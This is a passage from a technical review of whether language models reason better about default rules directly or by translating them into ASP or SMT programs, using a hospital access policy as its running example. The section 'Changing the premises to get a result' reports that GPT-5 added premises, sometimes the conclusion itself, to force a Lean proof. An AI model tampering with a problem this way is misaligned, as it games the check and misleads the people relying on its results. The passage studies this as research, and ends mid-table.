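The explanation cannot account for the lowest direct scores, however. In the skeptical mode, a model that correctly works out one extension and ignores the rest would get every True and False question right, since those answers hold in every extension. It could go wrong only on Unknown questions, so with the three labels equally common, it would score at least 67%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 42.3% and DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 39.3%, so they must have made other mistakes as well.

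GPT-4o-mini shows a similar pattern in the results of Xiu and Liu. With the few-shot prompt, it answered 116 of 500 Unknown questions correctly, fewer than it would be expected to get by guessing. This would fit a model that stops at the first extension. But its overall score implies that it also missed about a third of the True and False questions, for which one extension would have been enough.

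DeepSeek R1's low score is especially odd because an earlier version scored 0.976 on ASPBench programs with a single answer set. R1 also did worse here than DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length before answering. Misreading the sentences is unlikely to explain the low scores, at least for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Gemini wrote ASP without a guide or revisions, its programs gave the right answer to 96.5% of the skeptical questions.

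### Which part of the pipeline helps

LLM+ASP differs from direct reasoning in more than its solver, since it also gives the model revisions and a reference guide. Ishay and Lee measured versions without one or both of these, as well as a version with a different solver. These are the averages over the five models:

| Method | Skeptical | Credulous | BoardgameQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reasoning | 59.0 | 52.9 | 84.7 |
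| ASP, first program only, no guide | 88.6 | 87.4 | 63.4 |
| ASP, first program only, with guide | 80.7 | 80.3 | 57.6 |
| ASP, revisions, no guide | 92.9 | 84.3 | 82.1 |
| ASP, revisions, with guide | 90.5 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| SMT solver, revisions, no guide | 35.8 | 35.0 | 60.1 |

On MultiLogicNMR, the gain does not depend on revisions. The first program, written without the guide, beat direct reasoning by 30 points on skeptical questions and 34 on credulous ones. This design is roughly the same as NL2ASP's, but it did far better here than in Xiu and Liu's tests. Stronger models probably account for much of the difference. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 86.5% on skeptical questions in this setting, compared with 37.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model that Xiu and Liu used. The instructions may have mattered too, but Xiu and Liu do not print their prompt for NL2ASP.

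On credulous questions, revisions raised the average slightly when the models had the guide and lowered it by about three points when they did not. Without the guide, o4-mini fell from 89.5% to 82.0% and DeepSeek V3 from 65.0% to 57.0%. Ishay and Lee do not explain these losses. One possibility is that correct output can look wrong in the credulous mode, where a statement counts as true if at least one answer set contains it, even if others do not. A model that expects a single consistent answer might then change a correct program.

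On BoardgameQA, by contrast, the first programs scored more than 20 points below direct reasoning, and the pipeline matched direct reasoning only after revisions. The problems mix rules with arithmetic, priorities and facts that the model has to supply, so a first attempt has more ways to fail. A hospital that adopted translation without revisions because of the MultiLogicNMR results could get less accurate answers than it expected if its policy were more like the BoardgameQA problems.

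### The wrong kind of solver

In a control experiment, shown in the last row of the table, Ishay and Lee kept the revision loop but had the models write programs for an SMT solver, which uses monotonic logic. Accuracy fell to 35.8% on skeptical questions and 35.0% on credulous ones, close to guessing. On BoardgameQA it was 60.1%. All three scores are below those of models that answered without any solver, so an exact solver and a chance to revise are not enough to improve accuracy.

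The models' trouble with SMT was specific to defaults, since they could write working SMT programs for other problems. On logic grid puzzles and a planning benchmark, the SMT version beat the ASP version when neither had a guide, for example by 84.0% to 75.2% on one set of puzzles.

The hospital policy shows what goes wrong. A direct translation into classical logic looks reasonable:

```
doctor(D) and patient(P) and not ab(D,P)          => may_read(D,P)
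doctor(D) and blocked(P) and not emergency(P)    => ab(D,P)
```

Here `not` is classical negation, which requires `ab` to be false. Suppose we know only that Ana is a doctor and Tom a patient. To test whether Ana may read the record, the solver adds the claim that she may not and checks whether everything can still be true together. It can if `ab(ana,tom)` is true, which the formulas allow even though no rule supports it. The permission therefore doesn't follow. Its negation doesn't either, so the answer is "unknown".

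In ASP, `ab(ana,tom)` is absent unless some rule derives it, so the permission holds. As one would expect from this, the SMT models answered "unknown" on 94.5% of the skeptical problems and 72.5% of the BoardgameQA problems, though that was the correct answer for about a third.

Ishay and Lee call this a fundamental theoretical limitation, but also acknowledge that experts can write SMT encodings that handle exceptions. For the hospital policy, it is enough to replace "if" by "if and only if" and close off the facts:

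```
ab(ana,tom)       <=> blocked(tom) and not emergency(tom)
may_read(ana,tom) <=> not ab(ana,tom)
blocked(tom)      <=> false
emergency(tom)    <=> false
```

Now `ab(ana,tom)` must be false, and the permission follows. The same method finds both of Sinclair's extensions if one treats "sorry" and "not sorry" as separate statements. Rules that support each other in a circle need additional formulas. But when Tom blocks access, someone has to replace the third line.

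The experiment therefore shows what language models write for an SMT solver when nobody tells them how to encode defaults. A prompt that explained the "if and only if" method might raise the scores considerably, as o4-mini's 80.0% with the SMT solver on BoardgameQA suggests. DeepSeek V3 did better on the same benchmark with SMT (64.0%) than with ASP (41.5%), though it did best with no solver.

### How fair the comparisons are

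The wording of MultiLogicNMR favors translation. Its sentences come from ASP rules by template, so a model that translates them into ASP is reversing a mechanical step. A short script could find "if", "then" and "unless", reorder the pieces, add a minus sign for each "not", and score 100% with clingo's help. With good models, the pipeline nearly matches such a script, at 90.5%. Hospital staff do not write policies from templates, and translation scores fell sharply when Xiu and Liu had a language model reword the sentences.

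Random generation also produces rules that nobody would write. One rule in the Sinclair problem makes a person "not inexpensive" if he is not sorry, unless he is not sorry:

```
-inexpensive(X) :- -sorry(X), not -sorry(X), not numerous(X).
```

The rule can never apply because its condition and its exception are the same. Clingo processes the rule without difficulty, but a person or a language model may spend effort looking for a sensible reading.

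The word "unless" could hurt direct reasoning in particular. Under another rule, Sinclair is bad-tempered unless he is passionate, and he is passionate. In ordinary English, many people would conclude that he is not bad-tempered. In default logic, the exception only blocks the rule, so the label for "Sinclair is not bad-tempered" is Unknown. A model writing ASP will probably use `not` for "unless", which gives the benchmark's reading automatically. A model answering in English has to infer that reading, because the direct prompts in Xiu and Liu do not explain it. Some of the direct errors may therefore reflect a different understanding of "unless", which could be tested by adding a sentence to the prompt that explains the intended meaning.

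Those prompts also define the skeptical label Unknown too narrowly, as the case in which some line of reasoning yields neither the statement nor its negation. For the professor who is also the chair, some extensions contain the statement and the rest contain its negation, so none of the three label definitions fits, although the benchmark's formula gives Unknown. A careful model would probably still choose Unknown by elimination.

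The methods also use unequal amounts of computation. The direct prompts in Xiu and Liu ask for the label alone. A reasoning model such as o3-mini can still think before it answers, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemma3-27B had to produce the label immediately. MultiLogicNMRer works through every rule in its 100 to 200 calls, and its average gain of about 15 points over prompting is measured against models most of which could not write out any reasoning before answering. A fairer baseline would let those models write out the extensions first, or take a majority vote over 100 direct answers.

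Ishay and Lee used mostly reasoning models, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Their pipeline can check its result and try again, whereas the direct baseline answers once. This difference matters little on MultiLogicNMR, where the pipeline's first program was already far ahead, but it matters a great deal on BoardgameQA, where the pipeline needed its revisions to match the baseline. A direct model that reviewed its own answer might have pulled ahead again there. Ishay and Lee print the prompts for the pipeline but not for the direct answers, so it is hard to tell why two reasoning models scored so close to chance.

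Training data could distort the BoardgameQA results in the other direction. Ishay and Lee point out that the benchmark appeared in 2023, before their models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen its problems or similar ones. Kazemi and colleagues found in 2023 that language models performed poorly on it, especially without fine-tuning. The average of 84.7% two years later may reflect better reasoning, familiarity with the benchmark or both. This is less of a concern for MultiLogicNMR, which appeared at a conference in November 2025, when the models already existed.

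Small differences deserve little weight because, with 200 problems, an accuracy of about 85% has a sampling error of roughly 2.5 points. Repeating the runs on the same problems does not reduce this error. The average loss of 2.3 points on BoardgameQA could easily change sign with a different sample or with DeepSeek V3 left out. The gains on MultiLogicNMR are more than ten times as large as this loss.

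The age of the models is harder to correct for. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Direct accuracy on skeptical questions ranged from 39.3% to 88.5% among those in Ishay and Lee, so it would be risky to guess how a current model would score. If it reached 95%, and a pipeline's wrong programs still gave the right answer a third of the time by luck, the pipeline would have to translate more than 92.5% of problems faithfully to do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash already seem to exceed that rate on template text.

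### Newer tests and other logics

Most newer work measures either translation or direct reasoning, but not both on the same questions. The agent in *ASP-Bench* eventually solved all 128 problems, some of which involve default logic. This result is encouraging for translation with feedback, but it doesn't show how many problems a model could have solved directly.

*Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) compares language models on the quality of the rules they write when translating actual legal texts. Defeasible deontic logic adds obligations, permissions and prohibitions to defeasible logic. A similar test would show the hospital which model best formalizes its access policy, but not whether staff would get better answers by asking the model directly.

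In an early comparison from 2023, Antoniou and Batsakis tested GPT-3.5 on ten classic examples of defeasible reasoning and found a large gap between it and symbolic solvers, according to Xiu and Liu. We can learn little about current systems from ten textbook examples and a model that old.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, September 2026) is the most promising benchmark on which to base a new comparison. It uses ASPIC+, a formalism in which arguments built from premises and rules attack one another and preferences decide which attacks succeed. Its 1,440 problems cover twelve tasks. In one, the model translates a description in controlled English into a formal theory, and an engine checks whether that theory behaves like the intended one. In another, the model itself decides which claims stand.

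Deveci and colleagues checked their answer key by running a second, independent engine on all 11,400 versions of the theories behind the tasks, and its results matched the key on the status of every claim. This addresses a weakness of MultiLogicNMR, where clingo both produces the labels and answers the questions in the pipeline.

In the main tests, the models worked without a solver. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully solved 45.0% of the problems, and Qwen3.5-27B solved 39.3% with extended thinking. DeepSeek's score fell from 57.5% on the five simplest levels to 35.0% on the five most complex. These totals include tasks such as constructing a counterargument, so they are not comparable with the direct scores on MultiLogicNMR.

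Deveci and colleagues found that models that did well at formalization were not reliably good at judging which claims stand. A solver should help in this situation. One could test this by having a model formalize the theories from the second task, running its versions through the engine, and comparing the results with the model's own answers. Deveci and colleagues also mention LLM-ASPIC+ (Fang and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline that uses an ASPIC+ component to handle conflicts between arguments. Running it on the ArgGYM problems would extend the comparison beyond ASP and to newer models than those in either of the two main studies.

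## Whether errors disappear or move into the translation

Most of the translation scores so far come from template sentences, which always use the same word for the same property and mark every exception with "unless". People who write policies vary their wording more. To test the effect of looser wording, Xiu and Liu had GPT-4o-mini reword the MultiLogicNMR problems and kept the old answer labels. On skeptical questions with o3-mini, the accuracy of NL2ASP, which translates once and runs clingo, fell from 71.3% to 36.0%. When o3-mini answered directly, its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 55.5%.

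### The same problems in freer wording

Each cell shows percent accuracy on the reworded problems, first for skeptical questions and then for credulous ones.

| Model | Few-shot | NL2ASP | MultiLogicNMRer | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 55.5 / 63.1 | 36.0 / 38.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.8 / 47.7 | 35.7 / 37.8 | 57.5 / 62.9 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.3 / 45.0 | 34.0 / 33.6 | 48.5 / 55.3 | – |
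| Gemma3-27B | 45.9 / 56.3 | 36.0 / 36.0 | 55.8 / 60.0 | 44.7 / 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 40.7 / 44.4 | 33.3 / 33.7 | 53.3 / 59.9 | 59.1 / 68.7 |

NL2ASP scored between 33.3% and 38.0% with every model, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Direct answers beat it for all five models in both modes. MultiLogicNMRer did better than both, but its score also fell sharply, from 82.0% to 55.8% with Gemma3-27B on skeptical questions. That system keeps the rules in English, so the models have trouble reading the sentences as well as writing ASP code.

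Xiu and Liu write that every method does worse on the reworded text, but o3-mini's direct answers to skeptical questions improve by 3.6 points. That gain is about twice the sampling error, so it could still be due to chance.

Xiu and Liu report only answer accuracy, but the break-even formula can turn these scores into rough estimates of *t*, the share of problems for which the model writes a faithful program. If wrong programs give the right answer a third of the time (*g* = 1/3), o3-mini's *t* falls from about 0.57 on template text to about 0.04 on reworded text. It would need a *t* of about 0.33 to match the accuracy of its direct answers. The estimates depend heavily on *g*. If wrong programs never gave the right answer, *t* on the reworded text would be 0.36.

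A value of *g* near 1/3 is plausible because of the way these programs probably fail. One reworded fact gives Sinclair "an aura of allure and sophistication", while a rule applies to anyone who "exudes allure". A translator might write:

```
open_to_possibilities(sinclair).
allure_and_sophistication(sinclair).
-fatigued(X) :- open_to_possibilities(X), exudes_allure(X),
                not -eager(X).
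```

The program now has two names for one property, so the rule never applies. "Sinclair is not fatigued" should be True, but clingo's answer sets contain neither the statement nor its negation, so the answer is Unknown. A program with many such mismatched names would answer Unknown almost every time and score about a third, close to what every model scored. Counting the Unknown answers would show whether this happened.

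Clingo prints a notice when nothing in a program can produce one of its conditions, as with `exudes_allure` here. But it prints the same notice for any exception that does not occur. The correct hospital program triggers it whenever no patient has blocked access, so the notice is an unreliable sign of errors in default rules.

### How far the rewording changed the problems

Some of the fall may come from the test itself. If GPT-4o-mini changed the meaning of a problem, a faithful translation of the new text may not match the old label.

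Xiu and Liu used two automatic checks to prevent this. In the first, a language model compared the old and new sentences four times and had to find them equivalent at least three times. The second looked for different properties that shared a name. The example in the second check's prompt pairs the names without their minus signs, so that check would not catch a reversed negation.

In the example that Xiu and Liu print, rewording the template version reversed at least one negation in four of the ten rules. One template rule concludes that Sinclair is not relieved, unless he is not lonely or not sorry. The reworded rule drops all three negations, so he is "likely to feel relieved", unless he feels solitude or experiences regret.

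The reversals change one of the three answers. Originally, "Sinclair is not sorry" held in only one of two extensions, because "not relieved" could block it in the other. None of the reworded rules can produce "not relieved", and nothing else blocks the conclusion. Read literally, the text therefore has only one extension, and in it Sinclair does not express regret. The answer should now be True, but the published label is still Unknown.

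The instructions for rewording may have contributed to this. Their solved example also reverses the meaning, turning the exception "he is not mean" into a demeanor that seems "dull or unpleasant".

We can't judge from one example how common the damage is, but damage is unlikely to explain the whole fall. If every problem had lost one label in three, a perfect translator would still score about 67%. With *g* at 1/3, that assumption would also raise the estimate of *t* for o3-mini only from 0.04 to 0.08. The reworded text still contained enough information for the fine-tuned Gemma3-27B to reach 69.7% on credulous questions. A human score on the reworded problems would help to separate damaged problems from poor translations, but the three students in the study answered only template questions.

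Hospital regulations should be easier to translate than these paraphrases in one respect, because they tend to repeat defined terms. If a policy always uses the word "block", the translator is less likely to invent two names for it. The estimate of 0.04 is therefore a poor forecast for a hospital, though it does show that a high score on template text guarantees little.

### Three wrong programs for one policy

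Mismatched names tend to produce too many Unknown answers. Mistakes about exceptions are harder to notice because they affect only some cases. Here are three ways to mistranslate the hospital policy on blocked records and emergencies.

**Access requires proof that there is no block.**

```
may_read(D,P) :- doctor(D), patient(P), -blocked(P).
may_read(D,P) :- doctor(D), patient(P), emergency(P).
```

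**A block requires proof that there is no emergency.**

```
may_read(D,P) :- doctor(D), patient(P), not ab(D,P).
ab(D,P)       :- doctor(D), blocked(P), -emergency(P).
```

**The emergency exception is missing.**

```
may_read(D,P) :- doctor(D), patient(P), not ab(D,P).
ab(D,P)       :- doctor(D), blocked(P).
```

The table shows whether Ana may read Tom's record under each program.

| Program | Nothing known | Block | Block and emergency |
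|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes |
| Proof of no block | no (wrong) | no | yes |
| Proof of no emergency | yes | yes (wrong) | yes |
| No emergency exception | yes | no | no (wrong) |

All three programs run, and each has exactly one answer set in every case. The programs that require proof use strong negation where the policy needs default negation, and the effect of this error depends on where it occurs. Requiring proof that there is no block makes access too strict, while requiring proof that there is no emergency weakens the block and makes access too easy.

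The number of wrong answers depends on the mix of requests. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 980 involve patients with no block, 19 involve a block but no emergency, and one involves a block and an emergency. The program that requires proof of no block gets 980 requests wrong, and the staff would notice almost immediately. The one that requires proof of no emergency gets 19 wrong, but those doctors receive the records they asked for, so they have little reason to complain. The program without the emergency exception is 99.9% accurate, but its one error locks a doctor out during an emergency.

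Whether a line is wrong can also depend on the rest of the program. Adding a closed-world rule repairs the program that demands proof of no emergency:

```
-emergency(P) :- patient(P), not emergency(P).
```

Someone checking the translation one sentence at a time could reject a correct program because a needed rule is elsewhere in the program, or approve a wrong one by assuming a missing rule is elsewhere.

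### What revisions repair

Unlike NL2ASP, LLM+ASP can correct its programs. Ishay and Lee classified LLM+ASP's failures with four reasoning models on 300 logic grid puzzles and unusual Sudokus. None of these problems included default rules.

| Final program | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 360 | 18 |
| Exceeds 80 seconds | 17 | 9 |
| Has no answer set | 116 | 104 |
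| Returns a wrong answer set | 117 | 127 |
| Total | 610 | 258 |

Revisions removed 95% of the syntax errors but barely changed the number of programs that ran to the end and were wrong. Counting those with no answer set together with those that returned a wrong one, there were 233 before revisions and 231 after. Ishay and Lee suggest that syntax errors had been hiding other mistakes, which emerged once the programs compiled. (The totals with revisions nearly match the accuracies they report for their long reference guide, so the pipeline with the short guide probably failed less often.)

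With revisions, the number of wrong answer sets rose from 117 to 127, but the answers became somewhat more reliable. Four models and 300 problems gave 1,200 final programs. Without revisions, 707 of them returned an answer set, and 17% of those were wrong. With revisions, 1,069 did, and 12% of those were wrong.

Amonkar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in trip and meeting planning with Python and SMT programs. They allowed a revision only when a program crashed or found no plan, and these revisions fixed most of those failures. Wrong plans remained because they did not trigger a revision. In a sample of failed programs examined by hand, 95% of Qwen3's semantic errors were incorrectly defined constraints.

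Puzzles suit revision because each one has a solution, so a program with no answer set must be wrong and the model can keep revising it. The three faulty hospital programs all have an answer set, so this check would not catch them. A larger share of the wrong programs may therefore go undetected on default rules.

### When revisions make a program worse

Ishay and Lee also report how revisions affected accuracy on two benchmarks that involve exceptions or conflicting rules. Each cell shows accuracy without and then with revisions, using the pipeline with the short reference guide.

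| Model | MultiLogicNMR, credulous | BoardgameQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 → 93.8 | 78.0 → 96.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.0 → 98.3 | 65.5 → 94.7 |
| o4-mini | 59.5 → 84.0 | 51.5 → 85.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 76.5 → 73.5 | 53.5 → 91.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71.0 → 55.3 | 39.5 → 44.0 |
| Average | 80.3 → 81.0 | 57.6 → 82.4 |

On BoardgameQA, every model improved. On credulous questions, the average hardly changed because a large gain by o4-mini offset an average loss of about five points among the other four models.

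DeepSeek V3 lost nearly 16 points on the credulous questions, or about 31 of the 200 problems. It revised its programs 4.59 times on average, compared with 0.08 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it must often have replaced a program that gave the right answer with one that didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each lost three or four points, a drop small enough that it might not recur in another run.

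The difference between the benchmarks probably depends on how many first programs were already right. First programs were wrong on 42% of BoardgameQA problems, which left plenty to repair. On the credulous questions, both Gemini models had almost no room to improve, and any unnecessary change could only do harm. The loop depends as much on the model recognizing correct programs as on it recognizing wrong ones.

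### Wrong programs that the model approves

A false accept is a wrong answer that the model approves by choosing PASS. Ishay and Lee counted false accepts across all 1,000 problems in their study.

| Model | Approved | Approved but wrong | False-accept rate | Never approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 989 | 50 | 5.06% | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 982 | 86 | 8.76% | 18 |
| o4-mini | 958 | 119 | 12.42% | 42 |
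| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 938 | 130 | 13.86% | 62 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 667 | 249 | 37.33% | 333 |

These rates combine puzzles, planning and the two benchmarks in the previous table, so the rate for default rules alone could be higher or lower. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every skeptical question correctly, so it had no false accepts on them.

The stronger models approve fewer wrong answers, but these make up a larger share of their failures. If we count every unapproved result as a failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 61 problems and approved wrong answers to 50 of them (82%), while DeepSeek V3 failed on 582 and approved wrong answers to 249 (43%). Users of Gemini 2.5 Pro would rarely see signs of trouble and might stop checking, whereas users of DeepSeek V3 would see them often.

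This affects how much a system gains by falling back on direct reasoning when a program looks wrong. In the earlier example, detecting half of the wrong programs considerably lowered the required translation accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro flags at most 18% of the failures that remain after the loop finishes. It may have caught and repaired many others during the loop, but few of the remaining failures would trigger a fallback.

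### What the output can reveal

Some mistakes are visible in the output without any knowledge of the right answer. Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, list the ways in which ASP programs from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed on questions about spatial relations. The model reads sentences about where objects are relative to one another, and clingo works out the relation between two of them. From most to least common, the failures were:

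1. Clingo could not run the program.
2. The program returned one answer set with no answer to the question.
3. It returned one answer set with several answers.
4. It returned one answer set with a single, wrong answer.
5. It returned several answer sets.

A wrong answer can come from a very small omission. When a sentence placed U above N and to the right, the model wrote only that U was above N. The several answer sets came from facts such as this one:

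```
right("F","X"), down("F","X").
```

The model's code was supposed to place F to the right of X and below it, but clingo treats a comma in this position as "or" and returns one answer set for each possibility.

Each spatial question has exactly one answer, so a failure shows in the output unless the program returns a single, wrong answer. With default rules, some of the outputs that would signal failure in the spatial task can be correct. An answer set that contains neither a statement nor its negation may correctly mean Unknown, and several answer sets are the right result for the professor who is also the chair. A check that rejected these outputs would reject correct programs, and one that allowed them would miss two kinds of failure that it could catch in the spatial task.

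Kaur and colleagues tried to improve reliability with conformal prediction, a statistical method that decides how many samples to draw and which to keep. It can guarantee, at a chosen error rate, that the set kept contains at least one acceptable program. On questions with a single reasoning step, the method raised accuracy from 45% for a single sample to 80%. But they defined an acceptable program as one that clingo can parse, so the guarantee covers only syntax, and all three wrong hospital programs would count as acceptable. A guarantee about meaning would need a test of whether a program is faithful, which they did not have.

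### Tests from outside the model

The most encouraging result comes from *ASP-Bench*, whose agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and solved all 128 problems on every attempt. It made 320 runs in total, two for each easy problem and three for each hard one. A separate script checked each final solution against the problem's constraints. The agent could not see these scripts, so it could not tailor its answers to them.

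The agent ran code 7.7 times per hard problem on average, and 26 times for the hardest. On more difficult problems, it spent a larger share of this effort testing individual rules before it attempted a full solution. In one run on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks and an extra restriction, the solver could not find a solution in reasonable time. The agent then tried versions with one to three disks, saw that its rules worked and the program was just too slow, and made it efficient enough to handle four disks.

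The hospital could also use small test cases. Three of them, one with no block, one with a block, and one with a block in an emergency, would expose all three mistakes above. But if the model that misread the policy also writes the expected answers, a test can pass despite the misreading, so the staff who apply the policy should supply those answers.

The perfect score doesn't show that models now translate default rules without error. In *ASP-Bench*, the category called "default logic" covers soft constraints and preferences, which differ from the default rules discussed here. The problems were also favorable to the agent in other ways:

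- Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to create them.
- The agent's instructions went through five rounds of improvement, using a few of the easy problems.
- Each description states exactly which fields the solution must contain.

With a more restrictive interface to the solver, the same model completed 27 of 30 runs on the ten hardest problems. Even so, the result shows that semantic errors can almost disappear when the text is precise and the agent can test its work.

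### Changing the premises to get a result

A repair loop could also lead a model to change the problem until it gets an answer. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut looked for this in classical logic in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026). GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 problems into Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that software can check, and tried to prove or refute each problem's conclusion.

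When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, between 87% and 99% of their outputs compiled. Kim and colleagues found no systematic attempt to force a proof. They also asked for proofs of opposite answers to the same problem, since a model that proves both must have translated the premises differently. The models proved both answers on few problems, and often because the problem itself was faulty. When they could not prove the requested answer, they usually reported failure.

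Separating the two steps caused more problems. The models first wrote the premises and then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 nevertheless added premises in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues examined, it added the conclusion itself as a premise. On problems where GPT-5 added premises in only some runs, those runs took an average of 2.06 proof attempts, compared with 1.31 for the others. GPT-5 therefore seems to have added premises when it failed to prove the conclusion from the original ones.

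DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mistranslated the premises at the first step but almost never changed them at the second. A mistranslation leaves the two steps in agreement, and Kim and colleagues report that a language model judging the translations did not detect it. Even in the one-step tests, DeepSeek-R1 turned a question about a design by Max into one about a design that Max adores. This interpretation was explicit in its reasoning, but the judge missed the change.

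The two kinds of error require different checks in an ASP pipeline. Suppose the hospital fixes the program for its policy before any cases arrive. If a model then adds `may_read(ana,tom).` to get an answer, comparing the old and new programs will reveal it. But if the fixed program already contains `-blocked(P)` where the policy needs `not blocked(P)`, the comparison will show no difference. To catch that error, someone has to compare the rules with the policy or test them on cases with known answers.

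A translator also has fewer ways to go wrong with classical logic. Kim and colleagues' list of errors includes missing or misplaced negations and invented or omitted premises. It doesn't include confusing default negation with strong negation, because classical logic has only one kind of "not". Their error rates may therefore understate the risk of mistranslating default rules.

### How much error is left

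Clingo draws no false conclusions from a program, so almost every wrong answer in NL2ASP comes from the translation. On template text, using the solver reduced o3-mini's error rate on skeptical questions from 48.1% to 28.7%. On the reworded text, the error rate rose from 44.5% to 64.0% because the translation introduced more errors than the solver prevented in reasoning.

The stronger models and revisions in Ishay and Lee removed more than three-quarters of the errors on skeptical template questions, but the average on BoardgameQA did not improve. There is no comparable test of these models on reworded default rules, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain with ordinary policy language.

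The remaining errors are also harder to detect. In the puzzle counts, 81% of the failures without revisions were easy to detect because the program did not compile, ran out of time or had no answer set. With revisions, the number of failures fell by more than half, but only 51% of the remaining ones could be detected this way. The other 49% produced an answer set that looked like a solution.

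## Defaults whose exceptions are not written down

Clingo derives conclusions only from the rules and facts in the program, so even a perfect translation can lead to a wrong answer if the text leaves out something its readers know. People who state a default in ordinary language rarely list its exceptions. They expect the reader to know the common ones, to ignore irrelevant facts, and to let a rule about a narrow class override one about a wider class.

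### A penguin in four programs

Suppose a text contains only two statements, that birds fly and that Tweety is a penguin. It mentions neither that penguins are birds nor that they do not fly, whereas the penguin question in Kirkpatrick and Sterken states both. A literal translation is:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not -flies(X).
penguin(tweety).
```

Clingo returns one answer set, which contains only `penguin(tweety)`. No fact or rule in the program implies that Tweety is a bird, so the default does not apply to him and "Tweety flies" is Unknown.

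A model that notices this gap might add `bird(X) :- penguin(X).` The new rule is true, but it makes the answer worse, because clingo now concludes that Tweety flies. The model could then add that penguins normally do not fly:

```
-flies(X) :- penguin(X), not flies(X).
```

This gives two answer sets, as with the professor who is also the chair. Most people would say that the penguin rule wins because penguins are a special kind of bird. Logicians call this principle specificity, and some formalisms apply it automatically. Plain ASP does not, so the model has to replace the bird rule with one that makes an exception for penguins:

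```
flies(X) :- bird(X), not ab(X), not -flies(X).
ab(X)    :- penguin(X).
```

| Program | Answer sets | Skeptical answer to "Tweety flies" |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 1 | Unknown |
| With "penguins are birds" | 1 | True |
| With "penguins normally do not fly" as well | 2 | Unknown |
| With precedence for the penguin rule as well | 1 | False |

The model therefore has to supply three pieces of knowledge, and supplying only the first is worse than supplying none. ErgoAI, the solver in LOGicalThought, has a built-in way to rank rules, but someone still has to state the ranking. Nananukul and colleagues give their models a similar example in the instructions, in which birds eat worms, penguins do not, and a separate line makes the penguin rule override the bird rule.

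A model that answers directly will almost certainly say that Tweety does not fly. This is weak evidence of reasoning ability, because the example is so well known that the model may remember the answer. The answer is also wrong if it must be based only on the two sentences, as in an audit.

### Knowledge that no rule mentions

δ-NLI, which Rudinger and colleagues published in 2020, was an early dataset of defeasible inferences in everyday language. They built it through crowdsourcing from existing datasets for natural language inference, in which a system judges whether a premise supports a hypothesis. δ-NLI adds new information and asks how it affects that support.

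Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, show how much background knowledge a question about defaults can assume. The claim that Rob is late for work because he missed the bus becomes less plausible if we learn that he rides a bike to work. Learning that he rides a tricycle weakens it less, because adults do not usually ride tricycles and children do not go to work. A program could handle both cases, but its author would have to anticipate the exception for tricycles.

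Much like Xiu and Liu, Allaway and McKeown object that tests of this sort mix common sense with reasoning. This makes errors hard to explain, since they may come from missing knowledge about tricycles or from bad reasoning. But both abilities matter to someone who has to apply an incomplete policy.

### Beliefs that change for no good reason

Background knowledge helps only if a model can tell which facts matter. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested this on seven open-weight models. After a model accepted a generic such as "Birds fly", they added another statement and asked again whether the generic was true. The added statement was an exception ("Penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("Owls fly") or something unrelated. None of these should make a model reject the generic, because a generic allows exceptions.

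The tests used about 650 generics with real content and a second set of 260 pairs in which birds or mammals have an unnamed "property P". Agreement dropped significantly for every model, on both sets and after every kind of addition. On the generics with real content, unrelated statements reduced it below 50% for Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and Zephyr. Only OpenHermes stayed above 85% on both sets after unrelated statements.

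Leidinger and colleagues interpret the models' response to exceptions as similar to human non-monotonic reasoning. This conflicts with their own account, in which people keep believing that birds fly after hearing about penguins, while a classical reasoner gives up that belief. The models that changed their answer to "no" behaved more like the classical reasoner.

The results for "property P" are harder to interpret because the prompt itself contained the model's first "yes", and the model had no other reason to believe that birds have the property. Doubting the generic is understandable if the next sentence reports that eagles lack the property, but giving it up because of an unrelated statement is harder to defend. Agreement on real generics also dropped when the added statement and the question appeared in a new prompt without the earlier "yes", so being asked twice does not fully explain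 the drop.

A solver has the advantage of using only the connections written into its program. A fact about lions does not affect clingo's conclusion about Tweety unless a rule connects the two, and an exception for penguins leaves the rule about other birds in place. But the translator decides which connections to include. If the program lacks a rule about suspended doctors, Ana's suspension will not affect clingo's conclusions either, even though it is relevant.

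These models date from 2023, and the largest was Mixtral, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment still shows why a test of background knowledge should include irrelevant facts. Without them, a model that withdraws its conclusion after any new information will appear to recognise every exception.

### How much a new fact should count

DEFREASING tests relevance and specificity on a larger scale. Allaway and McKeown generated 94,671 questions from 8,726 generics about animals. Each question concerns an invented kind of animal, such as the wumox, so a model cannot recall whether it has a given property. In one example, cats sleep in trees and a wumox is a cat, which supports the conclusion that wumoxes sleep in trees. The model then receives more information and classifies it as making the conclusion more likely, less likely or neither.

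The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the twelve models. In the fourth row, the wumox is a cheetah. The last column gives the effect on an ASP program that contains the default and treats the information about cheetahs as an exception.

| Added information | Correct answer | Llama 3 | Mixtral | GPT-4o | Conclusion in ASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
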